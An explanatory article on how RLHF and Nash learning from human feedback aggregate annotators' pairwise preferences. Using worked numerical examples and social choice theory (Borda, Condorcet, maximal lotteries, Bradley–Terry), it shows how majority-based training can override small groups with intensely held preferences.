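# Pairwise Majority Aggregation and Intensely Held Minority Preferences in AI Training

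## Votes, utilities and training on comparisons

Pairwise majority aggregation turns many people's preferences into one choice by comparing options two at a time and finding which option in each pair more people prefer. Legislatures settle most yes-or-no questions this way. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a similar method in training. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person chooses, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that people choose. Some training methods are explicitly designed to produce the answer that a majority prefers to every other answer.

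Pairwise majority voting records which of two options each person prefers, but not how much better they find it. Someone who is nearly indifferent counts as much as someone with a great deal at stake, so a large group that would gain little from an option can outvote a smaller group that would lose a lot from it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. At that stage, it often continues from a question instead of answering it. A further phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds of work: instruction tuning, which teaches the format of question and answer; preference tuning, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to state as rules; and reinforcement learning on tasks such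 as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method of preference tuning, and this is where disagreement between people affects the model.

The classic description of the recipe is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors as annotators, who judge model responses to produce training data. For each of some 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked four to nine responses. The team then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons, each recording only that the annotator placed one response above another. To save money, the team collected most comparisons from only one annotator each. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

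These annotators followed written instructions and tried to infer what the prompt's author wanted, rather than simply voting for what they themselves preferred. A label is therefore a hired judge's opinion about what makes a good answer, and the people the answer would affect most may not be among the judges.

Some annotation interfaces record how strongly people prefer a response as well as which one they choose. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point version with no tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 developers instead added a term to the training formula that required a larger gap in score when the stated preference was stronger. They removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements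 at larger scale. When several people judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a 99–1 split.

With the labels in hand, developers train a reward model, usually a language model that they have altered to output a single number, the reward score, for any prompt and response. The bridge between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge chooses response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

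P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher score and grows as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's.

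Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself. Researchers call the model a policy at this point, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers also charge the policy for straying from a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage. The quantity to maximize is

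average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and λ sets the price of moving.

Training can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty in what users see. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. The score difference that reproduces this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the ideal solution of the formula above, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41/λ). If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, the trained policy produces A 60% of the time when λ = 1 and about 98% of the time when λ = 0.1.

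The procedure treats the labels as though they came from one slightly inconsistent person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a "mythical" representative user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. This does little harm if annotators want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. But when their preferences differ, the reward score is a compromise between them, determined by a statistical formula that nobody chose for that purpose.

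### Counting votes and adding up utilities

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has a vocabulary for such compromises. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) apply its terms to model training, treating annotators as voters and prompt-response pairs as candidates. The analogy is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, all of whom every voter can rank. In training, the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model has to score responses that no person ever judged. The analogy is close, though, for one prompt and a short list of responses.

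Suppose each of a hundred people has a utility for two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. A utility is a number between 0 and 1 for how good the response is for that person. For sixty of them, A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0.9. For the other forty, A has a utility of 0.1 and B has a utility of 1. For example, B could be a sound answer and A the same answer with a joke that the sixty find mildly amusing and the forty find degrading.

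Everyone votes for the response they prefer, and A wins by 60 to 40. In the usual terms, A has a *win rate* of 60% over B, the share of comparisons in which people choose it. Its *margin* is the win rate minus the reverse win rate, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. All of this rests on *ordinal* information, which covers which option each person prefers and nothing more. *Cardinal* information adds by how much, and with it the picture changes. *Total welfare*, the sum of everyone's utilities, is 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 64 for A and 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 1 = 94 for B. A utilitarian rule, which maximizes total welfare, picks the response that lost the vote. (Adding utilities assumes that one person's 0.9 is comparable with another's, which some economists and philosophers dispute.)

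The results diverge because choosing A over B raises utility by 0.1 for each of the sixty and lowers it by 0.9 for each of the forty. With a 60–40 split, B has the higher total whenever the forty care, on average, more than one and a half times as much as the sixty, and here they care nine times as much.

Comparing more than two options requires more terms. Suppose there is a third response, C. The sixty rank the responses A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

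- A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet winner.
- A *Condorcet loser* is an option that loses to each of the others by majority. C loses to A by 60 to 40 and to B by 100 to 0.
- A *Borda score* is an option's average win rate against the options it is compared with. A scores 0.6, B scores (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and C scores (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

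A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it in every contest, while B is the Borda winner because it has the best average. The terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, the founders of voting theory, whose argument over which kind of candidate should win dates to the 18th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. The argument matters for RLHF because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a reward model with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores it assigns will rank responses exactly by their Borda scores. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, adding C would raise B's reward above A's, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

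A Borda score reflects how many rivals an option beats and how often. Both are ordinal facts, so Borda scores do not measure the intensity of preferences, even though in this example they favour the response with the higher total.

### Two populations with the same votes

The same votes can also come from different utilities. Sixty people might instead give A a utility of 1 and B only 0.1, while forty give A 0.9 and B 1. Here A might be a plain explanation that everyone can follow, and B a technical one that is useless to most readers and slightly better for specialists.

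| | The sixty: A, B | The forty: A, B | Vote | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1, 0.9 | 0.1, 1 | A wins 60–40 | 64 | 94 |
| Its twin | 1, 0.1 | 0.9, 1 | A wins 60–40 | 96 | 46 |

In the twin, the majority is right by a wide margin even by the utilitarian's standard, and the forty lose very little. Yet each of the hundred people votes exactly as in the running example, so a reward model fitted to the votes gives A the same lead of 0.41 in both cases. The true difference in average utility is 0.30 in B's favour in the running example and 0.50 in A's favour in the twin.

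Changing the counting rule cannot fix this, because any rule makes the same decision when the votes are the same. A rule that selects A gives 64 out of a possible 94 in the running example, and a rule that selects B gives 46 out of a possible 96 in the twin. Tossing a fair coin gives an average of 79 in the running example and 71 in the twin, which is better than the wrong choice but worse than the right one in each case. More votes would not help, since a million people in the same proportions would still split 60 to 40. Full rankings do not help either. Suppose the sixty value C at 0 in both cases, while the forty value it at 0.5 in the running example and 0.95 in the twin. Each person's ranking of A, B and C is then the same in both populations, so the Borda winner is B in both. But B is the best response only in the running example, and is much worse than A in the twin.

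The argument assumes that people reliably pick what they prefer. Researchers often relax this assumption by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately instead of to the whole population. In the version that Gölz and colleagues use, someone with utilities u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β is that person's choice consistency. At low β, people waver more between options that they find nearly equal, so their choices reveal something about the intensity of their preferences. At high β, even a slight preference decides the label, so choices reveal less about intensity. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that in the limiting case, where choices follow the order of utilities without error, comparisons no longer reveal how intense a preference is.

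In the middle of the 20th century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others took the theorem to show that satisfactory social choices require more than ordinal preferences, which record how people rank options but not how strongly they prefer one to another. The running example and its twin show a simpler problem. They involve only two options and a single vote, so the paradoxes that three options can bring don't arise, but which response is better for people overall still depends on the strength of their preferences, which the vote doesn't record.

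Ouyang and colleagues, among the developers of RLHF, saw a version of the problem early. They wrote that matching the average annotator may be the wrong aim where people disagree, and that annotators from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. Other researchers have since proposed methods that follow the majority more strictly than RLHF does. The most prominent is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains towards a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons. If A and B are the only options and there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, NLHF's target policy always chooses A, in both the running example and its twin.

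A majority target can therefore override a small group who care strongly. It can also protect a large group from a small one with a trivial complaint, and the votes alone do not show which is happening. How often real disagreements over model responses resemble the running example more than the twin is an empirical question. When they do, deciding whether the result is a fault or a fair consequence of giving each person one equal vote requires a moral judgment.

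## How Nash preference optimization reaches the majority's choice

Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) to avoid two limits of reward models (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024). A reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent a population in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Its scores also depend on which responses annotators compared, which is why adding C could raise B's reward above A's in the running example.

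### A game between two policies

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and outputs P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Developers can start by prompting a language model to pick the better of two answers, then train it on human labels.

Policies produce responses at random, so the win rate of one policy over another is an average:

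P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Munos and colleagues treat this number as the payoff in a game. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other picks π′ and receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The policy they aim for is

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The goal of Nash preference optimization is to find the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. Every policy has a win rate of 50% against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy guarantees at least 50% against every rival. If both players adopt that policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

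Developers can't search every possible policy, so they approach the equilibrium by self-play, in which the model's own responses are compared with each other. The algorithms move in small steps because the simplest method, training the model on the best reply to its current policy, is unstable. In the cycle described above, the best reply to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A again. In Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a blend of the current policy and the original one. The preference model compares the two responses, and the result serves as the reward.

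Later variants change the opponent or the update. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) draw two responses from the current policy, determine which one wins, and make the winner more likely relative to the loser, while limiting how far the policy moves in each round. Direct Nash Optimization and SPPO instead estimate each response's win rate against the current policy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this estimate because it is hard to obtain accurately. All these algorithms aim for the same kind of equilibrium, and none of them measures how much better the winning response was.

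### Why a Condorcet winner takes everything

Voting theorists studied the solution to this game long before anyone trained a language model, and they call it a *maximal lottery*. A lottery selects each option with some probability, just as a policy does. It is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

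A margin is twice a win rate, minus one, so if a policy's win rate never falls below 50%, its expected margin never falls below zero. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, NLHF's target is therefore a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and extend it to cases where some people are indifferent, provided that those people choose at random. Each of them then adds half a vote to each side on average.

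A strict Condorcet winner, here called A, receives all the probability. Suppose a policy sometimes produces something else. Its margin against the policy that always produces A is zero when it produces A and negative otherwise, because a majority prefers A. Its average margin is therefore negative, so it is not a maximal lottery. Always producing A never has a negative margin against anything, so it is the only maximal lottery.

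A Condorcet loser, here called C, receives nothing. Suppose a policy produces C with some probability, and build a second policy by removing C and scaling up the other probabilities in proportion. Now compare the first policy with the second. When the first produces C, it loses on average, because a majority prefers every other response to C. When it produces anything else, the two policies are drawing from the same distribution and tie on average. The first policy therefore loses overall. (If it produces nothing but C, it loses to any alternative.)

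Neither proof uses utilities, so the result is the same whether the minority's loss is trivial or catastrophic. If there is a Condorcet winner, the size of the majority doesn't matter either, since winning 51% against each rival gives the same result as winning 99%. In the running example with C added, A receives all the probability, while B, with a total of 94 out of 100, and C, with a total of 20, both receive none.

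*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for cases without ties. There is always a smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it, and a Nash policy produces only responses from this group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the group's only member.

The case for maximal lotteries rests on a proof by Brandl and colleagues that they are the only rule, within a broad class, that meets two consistency conditions. The first is that if two separate electorates would each accept a lottery, the combined electorate should accept it too. The second is that adding variants of one option should not change the probabilities of the others. This is attractive for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways, although Halpern and colleagues point out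 that near-copies, unlike exact ones, can still change a maximal lottery. Both conditions concern only votes, so a rule can satisfy them and still choose the response with lower total welfare.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice, developers add a penalty to NLHF, as they do to RLHF. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

payoff to π = P(π ≻ π′) − τ × KL(π, reference) + τ × KL(π′, reference),

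where τ is the price of moving. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The update rule of Zhang and colleagues stops changing the policy when

π*(y) is proportional to reference(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

At equilibrium, a response's probability increases with both its probability under the reference policy and its win rate against the equilibrium policy.

In the vote of 60 to 40, let p be the equilibrium probability of A. Against this policy, A's win rate is 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p), because A ties with itself and wins 60% of comparisons with B. B's win rate is 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is 0.1 for any p. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, the odds of A against B are exp(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.1 the policy produces A 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.01 over 99.9% of the time. These figures are the same for the running example and its twin.

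With the same λ of 0.1, RLHF moved further, to about 98% for A, but the two penalties are on different scales. In RLHF the penalty works against a lead of 0.41 in reward, and in NLHF it works against a lead of 0.1 in win rate. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 0.5 in NLHF, while the fitted lead in RLHF grows without limit as a vote approaches unanimity.

A strong penalty for departing from the reference policy can protect the minority's response, B, but only to the extent that the reference policy already produced it. Suppose the reference policy produces the majority's response, A, just 10% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the trained policy then produces A about 23% of the time and B the rest of the time. If the reference policy favoured A instead, the same penalty would work against the minority. The balance depends on the model's earlier training, which carries no information about what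 A and B are worth to the people affected.

### Why RLHF can choose differently

An ideal reward model, as already noted, ranks responses by Borda score instead. The reason lies in how training adjusts the scores. It raises the score of a response that wins more often than the current scores predict and lowers the score of one that wins less often. The adjustment stops when, for every response y,

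the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the average win rate of y,

with both averages taken over all the responses z in the comparison set, including y itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda score (counting the tie does not affect the order). The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF with people who differ in ways the reward model cannot see.

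With only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the information to see how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues present this as a failure of RLHF, but NLHF would also select the majority's choice.

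RLHF and NLHF can favour different options once there are at least three to choose from. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people rank colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF therefore favours red. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and NLHF favours it.

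Maura-Rivero and colleagues call red a counterintuitive result, since three of the five people rank blue first. But the rankings are compatible with very different utilities:

| | Two people: red, green, blue | Three people: red, green, blue | Total: red | Total: green | Total: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is best | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 1 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Blue is best | 1, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.1, 0, 1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

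In the first row, the three people like red almost as much as blue, while the two dislike blue intensely. The majority's choice falls more than a third short of the achievable total. In the second row, the three care a great deal about getting blue, while the two hardly mind which colour they get. Borda's choice falls more than half short of the achievable total.

Using Borda counting amounts to guessing how strongly people hold their preferences. It gives the same value to every step in a ranking, as though everyone's first, second and third choices were worth 1, 0.5 and 0. With those utilities, the totals would be 3.5 for red, 3 for blue and 1 for green, half the Borda points. Red comes out ahead because the two people who prefer red rank blue last, while the three who prefer blue rank red second. The guess is reasonable if people's utilities are evenly spaced across the options, but the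 rankings can't confirm that they are.

This also explains the complaint that RLHF is sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. Everyone prefers red to green, so green should not win. Yet without green, both methods choose blue, and with green, RLHF switches to red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect. A defender of Borda could answer that including green adds information, because it shows that two people prefer even green to blue. But that information is only as reliable as the assumption of even spacing. Anyone who can choose which extra responses annotators see can also change the result.

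Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used a single prompt asking for a favourite colour and drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters. For each comparison, they picked two colours and one voter at random and recorded that voter's choice. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, a self-play method in the Nash family.

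- With the five voters above, the RLHF model answered red almost every time, and the SPO model answered blue almost every time.
- With green removed, both models answered blue almost every time.
- With three voters whose preferences form a cycle, the RLHF model always answered green, an arbitrary choice, while the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time.

The models behaved as the mathematics predicts, which was not guaranteed, because real training does not always reach the ideal solution. But the voters had only rankings, not utilities, so the experiment cannot show which model is better for welfare.

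### Cycles and minority views

The third result is the basis for a claim that Nash methods treat minority preferences better than RLHF does. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a Nash policy settles on a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three. An RLHF policy with a negligible penalty tends to collapse to one response either way. Liu and colleagues therefore describe mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences. Munos and colleagues make a similar argument about three types of people in nearly equal numbers. The Nash policy mixes three responses and shifts smoothly as the numbers change, while a small change can switch the RLHF policy entirely from one response to another.

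When there is a Condorcet winner, as in the running example, the Nash policy always produces the winner, so the 40% who favour B never get it. A proportional policy, which produces each response in proportion to how many people favour it, would produce B 40% of the time. The claim therefore depends on whether there is a cycle, and on how the policy divides the probability when there is one.

Suppose a hundred people judge three responses, X, Y and Z. Forty-five rank them X, Y, Z, thirty rank them Y, Z, X, and twenty-five rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 70 to 30, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 55 to 45. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability in proportion to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.5 between Y and Z, 0.1 between Z and X, and 0.4 between X and Y, so X receives 50%, Y 10% and Z 40%. Z is chosen four times as often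 as Y, even though twenty-five people rank Z first and thirty rank Y first.

The probabilities therefore do not follow the size of the groups, and they follow intensity even less. If the thirty people found Y excellent and the other two responses nearly worthless, while everyone else was almost indifferent among all three, Y would clearly be the best response overall but would still receive 10%. A response in a cycle can even receive zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses beat one another in a cycle, and the only equilibrium gives three of them a third each and the fourth zero, although two-thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the three.

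Liu and colleagues argue that a Nash policy would nearly always mix responses. They prove that if a fixed number of annotators rank responses at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. Their more general version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and people tend to rank heavier responses higher.

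The result is correct, but it offers minorities little reassurance. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks y above y′ is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. In the whole population, the response with the largest weight therefore beats all the others, and responses with different weights cannot form cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few randomly drawn annotators rank a huge number of responses. The resulting mixing comes from chance differences between annotators, and a larger panel judging the same responses would tend to remove it, so it would not reliably protect a group with a settled view of its own.

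Evidence from elections also suggests that cycles are uncommon when many people choose among few options. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50. A language model has far more than 50 possible responses to most prompts, so cycles could well be more common there, though they still would not reliably show who has the most at stake.

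### RLHF with one label per pair

The contrast between a Borda method and a Condorcet method assumes that the reward model learns from accurate win rates, such as 60%. Developers rarely have these, because they usually pay for only one label per comparison. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that when each pair of responses has exactly one label, RLHF also gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if the labels contain one. Each observed win rate is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beat, and a response that beat them all scores highest.

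The winner in this theorem is the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the winner among people. If a randomly chosen voter labels each of the three pairs in the five-voter colour example, red wins more often than blue, the true Condorcet winner. Red always beats green, because everyone prefers it. Red also beats blue 40% of the time, and so wins both its comparisons. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and the three colours tie.

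When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in the procedure Ouyang and colleagues described, the winner among the labels is just that annotator's favourite. A reward model learns from many prompts at once, so it partly averages out the effect of who ranked each one, and this averaging brings back the Borda behaviour.

Developers who collect several labels per pair can deliberately remove this difference between RLHF and NLHF. If they keep only the majority's preference on each pair, as many do, the reward model ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues recommend it for that reason. In the colours example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so RLHF would choose blue, as NLHF does. Switching from NLHF to RLHF therefore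 does not always avoid the majority's choice.

### Who uses Nash methods

Google DeepMind developed the original Nash method, and researchers at Tencent AI Lab and the University of Illinois developed the variant of Zhang and colleagues. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game beyond two players. Other recent work includes *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), an empirical study of Direct Nash Optimization. Anyone can try Nash-MD with TRL, a popular free training library from Hugging Face, and the *TRL documentation* includes instructions for using it with a small Qwen model.

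The published results are good by the field's usual measures. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one of their Nash models had a win rate of 59.8% over its RLHF counterpart. Zhang and colleagues used their method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which reached a win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following. Repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF that needs no separate reward model, reached 28.5% with the same preference model.

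Munos and colleagues used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the summaries, and Zhang and colleagues used AI models instead of human annotators to supply the training preferences. The "majority" in such a run is therefore an AI model's estimate of what people would choose, which adds another step where information about the intensity of their preferences could be lost.

These were research runs on fairly simple tasks or small models. Google DeepMind and Tencent have published research on Nash methods, but the papers do not establish that either company has trained a commercial chatbot with them. Lambert's account of post-training still describes preference tuning as using RLHF and related methods. There is too little public information to say what share of current models, if any, were trained with a Nash objective.

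## What inconsistent choices reveal about intensity

So far, everyone in the running example has always chosen the response they prefer. If people instead waver when two responses seem about equally good, many of the sixty will choose B on a given day, while the forty, who have a lot at stake, will nearly always choose it. The win rate then depends partly on how much people care, even though each label still records only a choice.

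### When the smaller group wins

If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with choice consistency β, A's utility lead of 0.1 for the sixty and deficit of 0.9 for the forty give it a win rate of

0.6σ(0.1β) + 0.4σ(−0.9β).

At β = 5, each of the sixty chooses A 62% of the time, and each of the forty chooses it 1% of the time. A's win rate is therefore about 38%, so B wins although sixty of the hundred people prefer A. RLHF and NLHF would both favour B because they learn from labels, most of which favour B. In the twin, where the sixty have the most at stake, the same β gives A a win rate of 74%. The two populations produced identical votes when everyone chose perfectly, but at β = 5 their data are quite different.

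| β | Each of the sixty chooses A | Each of the forty chooses B | A's win rate, running example | A's win rate, twin | Group size B needs to win, running example's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 71% | 43% | 62% | 11% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% | 74% | 20% |
| 16.1 | 83% | over 99.9% | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | 60% | 60% | nearly 50% |

The last column uses the running example's utilities but varies how many people prefer B. B gives higher total welfare whenever more than 10% of people prefer it. At β = 1 the labels come close to that standard, and at β = 50 they essentially reflect only how many people prefer each response.

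In the running example, A wins only if the sixty people who barely care still choose it more than five times out of six, or about 83% of the time. This happens when β is above about 16, but that value depends on the scale of the utilities, here 0 to 1, so the case is easier to judge by the percentage.

The pattern comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near zero it is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. If β is small enough to keep everyone on this stretch, A's win rate is roughly

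1/2 + (β/4) × (average of u(A) − u(B)).

The average difference in the running example is −0.30, so at β = 1 the approximation gives 42.5%, close to the exact 43.1%. Each label is then a very noisy measurement of a utility difference, and many labels together rank the two responses by total welfare. Gölz and colleagues cite an older result with the same logic: if each person votes for an option with probability equal to their utility for it, its vote count is an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

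The curve flattens further from zero because no probability can exceed 100%. At β = 5, a utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the preferred response to 12 percentage points above 50%. A difference nine times as large raises it to 49 points above, only four times as much. Each of the forty therefore counts four times as much as each of the sixty, but should count nine times as much by total welfare. Gölz and colleagues derive their worst-case bounds on lost welfare from this flattening.

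Even when the better response wins, its win rate does not show how much better it is. If all hundred people preferred B by just 0.1, A's win rate at β = 5 would be 38%, as in the running example, but B's average advantage would be only a third as large. Halpern and colleagues explain that such coincidences are unavoidable unless choice probabilities rise linearly with utility differences.

If the model is right, asking the same person many times would reveal how intense their preference is. Someone who chooses A 62% of the time has log odds of 0.5 in its favour, and someone who chooses B 98.9% of the time has log odds of 4.5 in B's favour, which recovers the ratio of nine. The choice theory paper *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) defines preferences this way, with the sign of the log odds giving the order of two options and their size giving the intensity. But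 preference datasets rarely ask anyone the same question twice. They pool single labels from many people, and the logistic curve compresses strong preferences before the labels are averaged.

### Majority votes and the Copeland rule

*Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of disagreement among annotators, describes keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair as standard practice. This does not change the winner when there are two responses and plenty of labels. If 62% of the labels favour B, B wins with or without the percentage. But when there are more responses, discarding the percentages can change which one wins.

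Suppose that only 15 people in a hundred prefer B, with the same utilities as before and β = 5. The third response, C, is worth 0 to the other 85 and 0.5 to the 15. Total welfare is 86.5 for A and 91.5 for B. With many labels on each pair,

- A wins 53% of comparisons with B,
- A wins 86% of comparisons with C, and
- B wins 98% of comparisons with C.

B has a Borda score of 0.72 and A has 0.70, so a reward model trained on all the labels ranks B first. Xiao and colleagues showed that training on majority verdicts instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks A first because A has two wins to B's one and C's none. Majority verdicts discard the percentages that favored B, which loses narrowly to A but beats C by a wider margin than A does. NLHF would choose A from either the full labels or the majority verdicts, because A is the Condorcet winner among the labels. The evidence for B was fragile,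 because without C in the comparison, RLHF would have chosen A from the full set of labels too.

Discarding the percentages also hides whether a preference was unanimous. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that any rule that chooses such a model using only majority verdicts will sometimes rank a response below one that everybody likes less. Standard Bradley–Terry training can make the same error in their setting, so they propose a version of the Copeland rule that puts unanimous preferences first.

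Keeping every label may not be enough, in practice, for a reward model to reflect how closely annotators were split. *Diverging Preferences* compared reward models trained on majority verdicts with others trained on each annotator's label. Even the models trained on all the labels gave contested pairs reward differences similar to those for pairs on which annotators largely agreed. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the loss function, the penalty that training minimizes, determines which voting rule a reward model follows, and it designs losses intended to reproduce the Copeland rule.

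### When better annotation removes the signal

Developers generally regard inconsistent labels as errors to reduce. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as a measure of annotators' ability. It defines the quality of a dataset as the average chance that a label matches the true order of two responses,

average of σ(β × |r(y) − r(y′)|).

This chance depends on both β and how much the responses differ. It is about 73% when β² times the variance of the responses' scores is 2, and about 84% when that product is 10. The recommendation is to find better annotators or compare more varied responses.

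That is good advice if there is one right answer and annotators sometimes miss it. If people want different things, a higher β moves the result down the table towards a head count. Asking each annotator the same question several times and keeping their most frequent answer would have the same effect. At β = 5, the sixty who prefer A choose it 62% of the time. With enough repetition, their most frequent answer would almost always be A, and A would win by 60 to 40 again.

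Detailed instructions also weaken the signal because they give annotators a common standard. AI annotators are even more uniform. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while AI annotators agreed on more than 90%. An AI annotator that can reliably detect a slight improvement will keep rewarding it, whether or not users care about it.

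People can also be very consistent about trivial things. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on inferring preferences from noisy choices, points to models in which the difficulty of a choice depends on more than the difference in utility. Choosing between two copies of an answer is easy when one contains a typo, though little depends on the choice. Two long explanations of a medical treatment may differ in a dozen ways and be hard to compare, even for a patient with a lot at stake.

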